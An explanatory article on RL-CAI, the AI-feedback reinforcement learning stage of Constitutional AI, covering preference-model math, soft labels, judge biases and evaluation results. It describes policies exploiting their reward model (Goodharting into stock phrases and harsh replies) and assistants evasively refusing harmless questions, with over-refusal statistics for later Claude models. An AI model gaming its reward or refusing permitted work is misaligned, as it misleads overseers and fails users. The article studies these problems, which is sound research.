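# RL-CAI: the reinforcement learning stage of Constitutional AI, trained on AI preference labels

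## What RL-CAI is and the problem it was built to solve

RL-CAI is a way of training a language model to avoid harmful answers, in which a language model rather than a person judges which answers are less harmful. It is the second stage of Constitutional AI, a training method that the AI company Anthropic published on 15 December 2022. A "feedback model" uses a written principle to choose between two answers to the same prompt. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Anthropic combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, used them to train another model to score answers, and then used reinforcement learning to train its assistant to give answers that score highly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the name RL-CAI for both the training and the resulting assistant.

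The written principles together make up the constitution. Bai and colleagues chose that word partly to emphasize that anyone who builds a general AI system has to choose some principles to govern it, even if they stay hidden or implicit. The broader technique, with or without a constitution, is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). It is a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and uses most of the same methods.

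### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control. In practice, RLHF is useful because qualities such as politeness or safety rarely have one correct answer that a person could write for the model to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

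First, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A preference model (PM), usually a language model modified to output a single number, then learns from these comparisons to score any answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy, the model that will respond to users, to produce answers that the PM scores highly.

A formula links the scores to the choices. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

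$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 percent, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88 percent. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the preference model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change them.

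Elo scores, familiar from chess, express the same idea on another scale. To compare its assistants, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better answer at each turn, then converted the win rates into Elo scores. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64 percent of the time. One point of preference-model score is worth about 174 Elo points, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), the paper on Anthropic's earlier assistant. If the preference model predicts people's choices well, its scores should agree with the Elo scores from human comparisons. The two often diverge late in training, so human comparisons remain the better test.

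The last step needs a safeguard, because the preference model is only an approximation of what people want. A policy that chases its scores without restraint can find answers that the preference model overrates. RLHF therefore usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model that training started from. In the general form that Liu and colleagues give, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \tau \, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

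Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from the reference model's, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

In the earlier work, Bai and colleagues set the coefficient of the KL penalty at just 0.001. Since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they thought it might be unnecessary. The Constitutional AI runs kept the same settings, so preventing the policy from exploiting the reward depended mostly on the quality of the preference model. An earlier experiment had tested how reliable such a model was. The researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two scores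 agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. Beyond that, the preference model used as the reward scored the policy higher than the independent one did, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the model it was trained against.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic had published this earlier assistant in April 2022. Crowdworkers supplied two sets of comparisons for it, and Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. For helpfulness, they asked a model for help with a task and chose the more helpful answer. For harmlessness, they tried to bait the model into saying something harmful, a practice called "red-teaming", and chose the *more harmful* of its two answers. A model trained on both sets is called an HH RLHF model, and one trained only on the helpfulness set is called a helpful RLHF model.

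Bai and colleagues found that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa, which means that each model systematically favoured the wrong answer on the other set. Training on both sets together largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better. When the researchers multiplied the weight on harmlessness by ten, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 percent in their smallest model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5 percent in their largest (52 billion).

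Even if a preference model can tell the two kinds of request apart, the policy may not handle both well. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model could probably score well on red-team prompts just by recognising the request as harmful and replying with something like "I can't answer that", which is far easier to learn than being useful. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the person out of it, an ideal they called a "hostage negotiator".

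Red-teamers always picked the worse answer, and the conversation continued from there, so Anthropic's comparisons beyond the first turn contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. The model could learn from them what to avoid, but little about what to do instead. Anthropic partly remedied this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

By December the company put more of the blame on its crowdworkers. In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues wrote that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that a single objectionable query could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive responses to harmful inputs, and said that asking workers to choose the worse answer might also have contributed. No experiment distinguished between the two explanations. The assistant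 also evaded harmless questions. When asked for the best career path for a woman, an HH RLHF model replied that it was unable to respond.

This difficulty persists in newer models. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 preference models on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons, some on helpfulness alone, some on harmlessness alone and some on both. The harmlessness-only models learned a strong preference for refusal. On a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look unsafe, they favoured the refusal in 98.7 percent of the cases where refusing was right, but favoured the answer in only 5.8 percent of the cases where answering was right.

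The models trained on both goals often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on only one. Of the test items that at least one specialist judged correctly, the mixed models got about 57 percent right on helpfulness tasks and 62 percent on harmlessness tasks. This is a strict measure, because two specialists with opposite leanings will together get more items right than a single model could. The more telling evidence came from inside the models, where nearly half of the neurons the researchers associated with helpfulness and harmlessness served both goals. When the researchers copied those neurons' activity from a specialist into a mixed model, the helpful and harmless versions pushed it in opposite directions. The models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Anthropic found that the conflict affects larger models less, so it is unclear how much of this applies to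 large assistants.

### Why Anthropic turned to AI feedback

Bai and colleagues gave four motives for the new method, one of which was to end evasive answers. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but useless, so they wanted one that would still decline to help with unethical requests while always engaging and explaining why. Ending evasion also mattered because Anthropic hoped to automate red-teaming by having models generate the attacks. Intensive training of that sort would otherwise have produced an assistant that refused to help.

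The broadest motive for "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" was scaling supervision, which means using AI to help people supervise AI with less human effort. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human labels, and the researchers wanted to see how far a list of roughly ten to twenty principles could replace them. They also had in mind more capable systems, whose work people may be unable to check unaided. As the paper acknowledges, this longer-term argument depends on the supervising model keeping pace with the model it supervises and remaining aligned with what people intend. Experiments on the models of 2022 could test these conditions only indirectly. The paper also acknowledges that automating supervision may obscure how decisions get made.

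RL-CAI was also meant to make training more transparent. Even when a company publishes its human labels, nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and work out their combined effect. People can read a short list of plain-language instructions, and a model can write out its reasoning when it applies them. The list states what the developer asked for, but testing is the only way to find out whether the trained assistant behaves accordingly.

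The remaining motive was speed. A developer who relies on human labels has to collect new ones when the objective changes, while one who uses AI feedback can rewrite the principles and run the labelling again. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a policy memo of April 2023, adds that the method does not require exposing crowdworkers to potentially offensive model outputs.

### The supervised stage

Before its reinforcement learning stage, Constitutional AI has a supervised stage, SL-CAI, in which a model corrects its own answers. The researchers start with a helpful RLHF model, which will usually comply with a harmful request. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it names an app that can do this. They then prompt the model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it writes that the hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Finally, they ask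 it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revision advises against the hacking. Bai and colleagues repeated this cycle four times for each prompt, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model that had not had RLHF on the revisions from all four rounds, adding ordinary answers from the helpful RLHF model to keep it useful. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when told to revise directly, but the researchers kept the critiques because they might help show how the model reasons.

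The supervised stage comes first because, in reinforcement learning, the policy learns only from answers it produces. If it almost never produces a thoughtful refusal, the preference model can rarely reward one, and training needs a long period of exploration to find any. Fine-tuning on revised answers moves the policy close to the wanted behaviour at the start, which reduces the need for exploration and shortens the reinforcement learning. Using more principles did not make the revisions score higher on harmlessness, but it made them more diverse, which also helped exploration by giving the later stage a wider range of answers to choose among. The SL-CAI model is then both the starting point of the policy and the source of the answer pairs that the feedback model compares.

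### What people still supply

The abstract on Anthropic's announcement page for *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes a list of rules or principles as "the only human oversight" in the process. This is nearly right about the harmlessness labels but too strong as a description of the whole procedure.

All the helpfulness labels came from people. Bai and colleagues trained the preference model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, so more than two fifths of its training data was human feedback. The model that wrote the critiques and revisions had also been trained with RLHF on human helpfulness data. The researchers expected that extensive prompting of a pretrained model could eventually replace these human labels too, but they did not try it.

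In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had written 42,496 of the 182,831 red-team prompts used for the harmlessness comparisons. A language model generated the rest after seeing a few examples. Human ideas of a harmful request therefore shaped the situations in which the assistant learned to be harmless.

The researchers also wrote examples by hand and included them in the models' prompts to demonstrate the task. Some show how to criticise and revise an answer. Others show the feedback model how to judge two answers against a principle, in some cases with the reasoning written out. These examples contain only a handful of human judgements about harm, but the models use them every time they produce a revision or a label.

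The principles are the most concentrated human input, with 16 for the supervised stage and another 16 for the comparisons in RL-CAI. Bai and colleagues chose them for research purposes in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them before wider use. Anthropic noted in the 2023 memo that its commercial assistant, Claude, used different principles.

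## How a model's judgements become a reward

### What the feedback model reads

To produce one label, the SL-CAI model writes two answers to a red-team prompt. The feedback model, a separate language model, then receives the conversation, one principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and the two answers, marked (A) and (B). The text ends with "The answer is:", and the feedback model predicts what comes next. A few completed examples in the same format come before the question to show how to reply, each with its own randomly drawn principle.

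Bai and colleagues used a pretrained model as the judge. It had learned to predict text but had not been trained with RLHF, so its judgement is a prediction of which letter would come next in such a document.

The policy also starts from the SL-CAI model, so the preference model learns from the kind of answers the policy will give, at least early in training. The two answers in a pair also need to differ for the preference model to learn much from comparing them. In a follow-up from Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a partly trained helpful model write the pairs, because models give less varied answers after more RLHF.

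The 16 principles overlap heavily. The simplest is "Please choose the response that is the most helpful, honest, and harmless", and another lists the same three qualities in a different order. Some cover particular harms, such as racism or encouraging crime. One is to choose the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi, and two are only about a friendly or respectful manner. Three are meant to keep the model from taking harmlessness too far. One of these calls for the less harmful answer but adds "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Bai and colleagues tried this kind of wording to counter over-reactive and accusatory answers, and it seemed to help.

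### From label to score

Suppose the feedback model gives (A) a log probability of −1.2 and (B) a log probability of −0.5. As ordinary probabilities, these are about 0.30 and 0.61. The remaining 0.09 belongs to other possible continuations, and dividing each number by the sum of the two removes it:

$$p_B = \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-1.2} + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.67, \qquad p_A \approx 0.33$$

This pair of numbers is the soft label. A hard label would record only that B won, as 0 and 1.

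The preference model scores each answer separately, without seeing the principle. Training adjusts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which measures how far the model's predicted preference is from the label:

$$L = -\,p_A \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; p_B \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function that turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in RLHF. If $d = r_B - r_A$ is B's lead, the slope of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p_B$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when the predicted probability equals the label:

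$$d = \log \frac{p_B}{p_A} = -0.5 - (-1.2) = 0.7$$

For this pair alone, then, the loss is lowest when B's score leads by 0.7, the difference between the two log probabilities. With a hard label of 1 for B, the slope would never reach zero, because widening B's lead would always reduce the loss a little more.

The preference model has to fit more than 300,000 comparisons, so it cannot match the score gap implied by every label. When it cannot distinguish similar pairs, it does best by matching their average label. For example, if the feedback model labels two such pairs 0.9 and 0.5 under different principles, the average is 0.7 and the best score gap is about 0.85. Each label reflects only one principle, but the preference model blends all 16 by learning from many such pairs.

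Bai and colleagues reported that soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, and that drawing from many principles made the preference model notably more robust than using a single principle throughout. They presented both findings as impressions, without measurements.

Later work on language models as judges supports the use of soft labels. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared taking a judge's single most likely answer with averaging over all its possible answers, weighted by probability. The average agreed better with human choices in 92 of 120 cases. They measured the accuracy of the judgements but did not train an assistant on them. There is reason to expect a benefit in training as well. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), giving less weight to uncertain judgements keeps noisy labels from creating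 errors that a policy can exploit. A soft label near 0.5 has much the same effect, because it trains the preference model to give the two responses similar scores.

### Reasoning before choosing

Bai and colleagues also tried a version in which the feedback model reasons in writing before it chooses. They used the helpful RLHF model because it usually wrote better reasoning than the pretrained model. They put the question in conversational form and started the reply with "Let's think step-by-step". They also wrote reasoning by hand for the examples at the start of the prompt.

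By the end of this chain of thought (CoT), the model has usually stated which answer is better, so the probability of the matching letter is close to 1. That probability mostly reflects the conclusion the model has already stated, which makes it a poor measure of how close the decision was. Reasoning several times and averaging the results would have given softer labels, but would have taken several times as much compute.

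The researchers instead clamped the probabilities, forcing them into a fixed range. A range of 20 to 80 percent improved results slightly, and 40 to 60 percent improved them further, so they used the narrower range for their main results. Without clamping, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses. These comparisons were also qualitative.

The formula for the best gap shows how much clamping changes:

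| Label for B before clamping | Best gap, no clamping | Best gap, 20–80% | Best gap, 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Clamping the probabilities to 40 to 60 percent keeps the direction of each preference but loses most of its strength, so a near-certain judgement and a moderately confident one get the same label. This is not a serious loss, because the original probabilities are mostly poor measures of confidence after a chain of thought.

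Wang and colleagues observed the same sharpening in newer models. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two answers on a standard benchmark, the spread of its judgements fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy also fell slightly, from 90.5 to 88.6 percent. For the smaller models they tested, however, reasoning usually helped with these choices, sometimes by a lot. Reasoning did more harm when judges scored each answer numerically. The results therefore support softening CoT labels more clearly than they support dropping the reasoning.

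### From labels to reinforcement learning

The feedback model labelled one pair of responses for each red-team prompt. Bai and colleagues then trained a single preference model on these labels and the human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure is ordinary RLHF.

Reinforcement learning needs prompts but no new labels, so the researchers could generate many more prompts. They reused every prompt from the supervised stage and added 491,142 red-team prompts and 474,300 helpfulness prompts written by a model. People had written about 14 percent of the total, which was nearly 1.3 million. Every reinforcement learning run in the study, including those trained on human harmlessness labels, used the same prompts, so differences in prompts cannot explain differences between the assistants.

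The policy is never given the constitution during this stage. The principles affect it only through the scores of the preference model, which was trained on the labels. As training changes the policy, its answers may come to differ from those the preference model was trained on. Bai and colleagues suggested collecting new AI labels on the policy's latest answers during training, which would be easy to automate, but left this for future work. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee and colleagues later had a language model score the answers directly, without a preference model.

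### Whether models could judge harm

The procedure depends on the feedback model making good choices. To check whether language models could do so, Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 pairs of answers that Anthropic's researchers had ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Models already got well over 90 percent right on the 221 pairs from an earlier study, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones. Most concerned subtle harms, and in some the correct choice was a harmless and helpful answer over an evasive one.

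Pretrained models answered the questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers compared them with preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The pretrained models improved with size but did not fully match the preference models at 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Chain-of-thought reasoning raised accuracy significantly in the larger models, and averaging the probabilities from five separate chains of thought raised it slightly further. The researchers expected from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would be competitive with preference models trained on human labels.

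The researchers also tested whether the model's probabilities were well calibrated. When a well-calibrated judge gives answers a 70 percent chance of being better, about 70 percent of them turn out to be better. The 52-billion-parameter model's labels were reasonably well calibrated on the test questions, and the researchers suspected that this was why soft labels worked so well.

In a further test, models judged whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 red-team conversations. Worked examples and CoT both improved accuracy significantly. These were clear cases, however, because the researchers kept only conversations that the crowdworker and an independent reviewer had both rated at the same extreme of the scale.

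The score on the 438 questions was enough to make the method worth trying, but it did not measure the accuracy of the training labels. Those labels compared two answers from the same SL-CAI model, which had already learned to avoid obvious harm, so the differences were probably often small. Anthropic's researchers had also decided which answers to the 438 questions were right, so a high score shows agreement with them in particular.

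### Which principles work

Bai and colleagues did not measure how well each of their principles worked. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested 185 principles drawn from Anthropic's constitution, other AI research, public input and psychology. They had Llama-3-8B, a small open model, apply each principle to 1,800 conversations and checked how often it chose the same answer as people had.

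On average it agreed with people 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 for guessing. The best principle, about caring for those close to you, reached 62.5 percent, and the worst reached 51.1. Principles that described what a good answer does had 27 percent higher odds of matching the human choice than principles about what to avoid. For example, if a principle about what to avoid matched people 55 percent of the time, one about what a good answer does would match them about 61 percent of the time. Principles about character traits did slightly worse than principles about behaviour.

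The pattern changed once the researchers trained models on the labels. They trained one with 58 principles from Anthropic and another with 15 of those, picked by a statistical method that removes overlap. Llama-3-8B then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, one principle at a time. The trained models did best on principles about avoiding something, such as aggression, where they won about 63 percent of comparisons, but they won only about 25 percent on a principle about putting humanity first. They averaged about 46 percent across all 58 principles, so the judge slightly preferred the starting model overall.

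Both trained models nevertheless did better than the original on separate safety benchmarks. The model trained with 15 principles scored 0.68 on resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), compared with 0.58 for the model trained with 58 and 0.45 for the original. The 58-principle model did slightly better on a test of misuse. A short list can therefore do about as well as a long one, which is consistent with the heavy overlap among Anthropic's 16 principles. The study is weaker evidence about how to word a principle for RL-CAI, because a small model made all the judgements and the training used neither a preference model nor reinforcement learning.

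Kundu and colleagues based their principles on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They used the resulting labels to train a preference model, which detected conventional harms better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. More specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues acknowledged that such a general instruction leaves important ethical questions to an opaque model.

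### Where the labelling breaks down

Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that a model prefers it. Any consistent error in the model's judgement can therefore end up in the reward.

The most relevant test of such errors is *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), which asked 11 language models to say which of two answers was safer, or call a tie. This is nearly the same task as the feedback model's. In one experiment, both answers had the same content, but one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The correct verdict was always a tie, since an apology does not make the text after it any safer. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version, and most of the other judges also favoured it.

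The effect was smaller when the two answers came from different models, as in an ordinary evaluation. In that case, adding an apology to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant, and combining several judges reduced the problem but did not remove it. The order of the answers also influenced the verdicts. If a feedback model had the same weakness, its labels would teach the preference model to reward apologies, and the policy could raise its score by apologising more.

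Style can mislead automated judges too. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers in different styles, which had almost no effect on human judgements. But when they rewrote unsafe answers as stories, some automated judges were more likely to label them safe.

AI judges have produced their worst results on answers to adversarial prompts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of four automated safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Accuracy was poor even when the harmful request used no special trick, which is the case closest to Anthropic's red-team prompts. One judge was right on 45 percent of one model's answers and 58 percent of another's. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

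These figures probably overstate the problem for RL-CAI. The researchers used only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the easy refusals. The judges also rated answers one at a time, whereas a judge in RL-CAI only has to pick the less harmful of two. Still, the study is good reason not to assume that a judge that does well on ordinary test questions will do equally well on red-team conversations.

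Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated evaluators on the same answers to harmful requests. When asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two evaluators flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody.

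One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the answers. The evaluators all agreed on 928 of these, but the other 112 included 39 of the 48 that the researcher had judged harmful. The evaluators' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The highest score came from a GPT-4o prompt that spelled out what counted as harmful. This is modest evidence for writing the criteria down, since the prompts also differed in other ways. Many of Anthropic's 16 principles instruct the feedback model to choose the "less harmful" answer without defining what makes an answer harmful, so the choice depends on the model's own judgement.

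When a label is wrong, it is also hard to find out why. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, point out that an AI judge gives a verdict and sometimes a rationale, but does not separately record the decisions behind it, such as whether the user was asking for practical instructions. In their alternative, a language model answers a fixed set of questions about the prompt and each response, and eight written rules turn its answers into a preference, so anyone can retrace how a label was produced. The rules still depend on the model reading the prompt correctly, and in a test on 200 prompts it failed to give a usable reading of eight, all of them harmful prompts about self-harm.

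## What the 2022 experiments showed about harmlessness and evasive answers

### How crowdworkers compared the assistants

The main test of RL-CAI used open conversations in which crowdworkers chose between two models' answers at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 of these choices for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, and calculated separate Elo scores for the two qualities. The choices covered 24 snapshots, or copies of the models at different sizes and stages of training. If every snapshot appeared equally often, each took part in about 860 helpfulness and 680 harmlessness comparisons, which is roughly enough to detect a lead of 50 Elo points but too few to detect one of 10.

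Among the largest models, with 52 billion parameters, the order on harmlessness from best to worst was:

1. RL-CAI with chain of thought
2. RL-CAI
3. HH RLHF
4. SL-CAI
5. helpful RLHF

Helpful RLHF scored higher on helpfulness than HH RLHF, which scored higher than SL-CAI. The two RL-CAI models became much more harmless during training without losing much helpfulness, and at any level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the models trained on human labels. The version with chain of thought was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without it. Bai and colleagues plotted the Elo scores but did not list them, so the order of the models is clearer than the exact gaps between them.

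The graphs also show that both RLHF models' harmlessness scores fell late in training. Bai and colleagues thought the helpful model was becoming more willing to assist with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. They suspected that the HH RLHF model was becoming more evasive, which could lower its score because they had told crowdworkers to choose the more thoughtful and open answer over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless.

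### Declining without evading

The paper's appendix gives an example of the answers crowdworkers compared. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the HH RLHF model replied, "I'm sorry. I won't respond". RL-CAI with chain of thought also declined, but it explained that theft is illegal and hurts store employees and other customers. It then suggested assistance programmes, finding a job or asking family for help, which made its answer, unlike the first, useful to someone short of food.

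The HH RLHF model answered some sensitive questions. When a user asked how to save a relationship with a husband who hits her, both HH RLHF and RL-CAI condemned the violence and recommended a domestic violence hotline. But the HH RLHF model tended to evade questions that touched on race, religion or crime, even when they had reasonable answers. For instance, it refused to discuss why so many Black and Brown people are in prison, while RL-CAI described racial bias in the justice system.

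Bai and colleagues found RL-CAI "virtually never evasive", but this was their impression from reading its answers, and they reported no rate. They also judged RL-CAI with chain of thought to be about as harmless as HH RLHF in these samples, and much less evasive. If that is right, much of its lead over HH RLHF on the harmlessness scale probably came from the preference for less evasive answers.

### Why the result does not isolate AI labels

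RL-CAI beat HH RLHF, a model trained on human harmlessness labels, but this does not establish that AI labels are better than human ones. The two models also differed in other ways, most importantly in the standard used for labelling. The human labels came from an earlier project in which Anthropic asked crowdworkers only about harm, and probably rewarded evasive answers. HH RLHF therefore learned to give evasive answers, which the later test penalised.

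The new instructions to penalise evasion seem to have had a large effect on harmlessness scores. HH RLHF led helpful RLHF by much more in the earlier project's tests than in the new ones, and Bai and colleagues believed that penalising evasion had narrowed the gap by lowering HH RLHF's score and raising helpful RLHF's. The crowdworkers had also changed. Most of the earlier ones came from Upwork and MTurk, while those in the new tests came from Surge AI.

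The assistants also started from different models. Both RLHF models were trained from pretrained models, while RL-CAI was trained from SL-CAI, which had already learned from revised answers that were rarely evasive. Some of RL-CAI's willingness to engage may therefore come from the supervised stage rather than from the source of the later labels. A fairer test would have started both assistants from SL-CAI and collected new human labels under the new instructions. Bai and colleagues did not run this test, but Lee and colleagues later compared human and AI labels under more controlled conditions.

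The comparison between RL-CAI and SL-CAI, its starting point, avoids these problems because the same pool of crowdworkers judged both under the same instructions. RL-CAI was more harmless, so reinforcement learning on AI labels improved harmlessness beyond what the supervised stage had achieved. The new instructions are a sensible standard for an assistant, since a refusal with reasons is more useful than one without. By that standard RL-CAI was the better assistant, though it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI labels.

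### The absolute harmfulness score

The experiments also scored harmfulness directly, without comparing two answers. In earlier red-teaming work, crowdworkers had each tried to get a single model to say something harmful, then rated their success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues trained a language model to predict this rating from the text of the conversation. They used it to score snapshots of the 52-billion-parameter assistants on 64 hand-picked red-team prompts that were kept out of training. Each snapshot's score was an average over 256 answers per prompt.

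By this measure, the helpful RLHF model became more harmful as training went on, while the HH RLHF model and both RL-CAI models became steadily less harmful. The HH RLHF model's harmlessness Elo fell late in training even though its answers were not becoming more harmful, which supports the researchers' explanation of the Elo scores. A flat refusal counts as harmless on the absolute scale, but in the comparison tests it loses to a refusal with an explanation.

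The absolute score is good evidence that a model can become less harmful without any human harmlessness labels. It is weaker evidence that AI labels work better than human ones, since training on human labels also lowered the score. Bai and colleagues warned that the ratings might be poorly calibrated, because crowdworkers differed on what deserved a 2 or a 3. The scoring model was trained on those ratings, so it could reproduce any miscalibration. The test also used only 64 hand-picked prompts, a small sample of the ways people misuse an assistant.

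### What happened with too much training

When RL-CAI training went on too long, the assistant became overly harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added the same comforting phrases to most of its answers. When one user asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the over-trained model condemned terrorism at length, offered to listen, and finished with "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

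Bai and colleagues called this Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start to aim at it. Here the measure is the preference model's score.

A mild preference in the labels can make a stock phrase a fixed habit in the assistant. Suppose the feedback model gives answers that end with a kind word a 55 percent chance of being better. The preference model would learn to score such answers about 0.2 higher, so the policy could gain 0.2 on every red-team prompt by adding a kind word, whether or not it suits the question. Anthropic's KL penalty was too weak to prevent this, because the habit would have to add 200 to the KL divergence to cancel the gain, which is at least twice the usual total.

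Harshness could develop in the same way. Many of the principles ask which answer is less harmful or more ethical, and a stern condemnation may look like the safer choice. Even the samples that Anthropic published to illustrate the finished assistant contain traces of this. When a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, RL-CAI with chain of thought called the stereotypes "incredibly offensive" and recommended therapy if the user was struggling with these issues. It also urged the user to become an equal opportunity employer, although the question had nothing to do with hiring.

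Bai and colleagues reworded principles, used all 16 of them, and trained on soft or clamped labels partly to reduce harsh and stock responses. These changes seemed to help, but the researchers did not measure how often such responses still appeared.

### Over-refusal in deployed assistants

Researchers now usually call the problem over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones like this.

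Two widely used tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, consist of such requests. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that XSTest has 250 safe prompts written by hand and OR-Bench has 80,000 prompts in ten categories. The XSTest researchers found that models often refused because they reacted to particular words. Current models largely pass tests of this kind. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found little room for improvement on the classic over-refusal sets.

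Anthropic's own tests in 2025 also found low refusal rates for benign requests on sensitive subjects: 0.13 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.05 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23 percent for Opus 4.5, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Opus 4.5's mistaken refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. When requests were harmful, 99.78 percent of its answers were harmless. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports 98.76 percent for Opus 4.1. Anthropic revises its test prompts between releases, so small differences between reports may mean little.

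Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has comparable figures for several models, in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The tests covered the developer interface (the API) with no added instructions and the consumer site claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions, including some about safety.

| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
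|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Each model gave more harmless answers on claude.ai, but also refused more benign requests there. The tension Anthropic described in 2022 therefore still exists, but the increase in refusals is now small. Fable 5.1's share of harmless answers was nearly five percentage points higher on claude.ai, and it refused about one more benign request in 300. The trade-off also varies by model. Sonnet 5 refused the most benign requests in both settings but was not the most harmless model in either.

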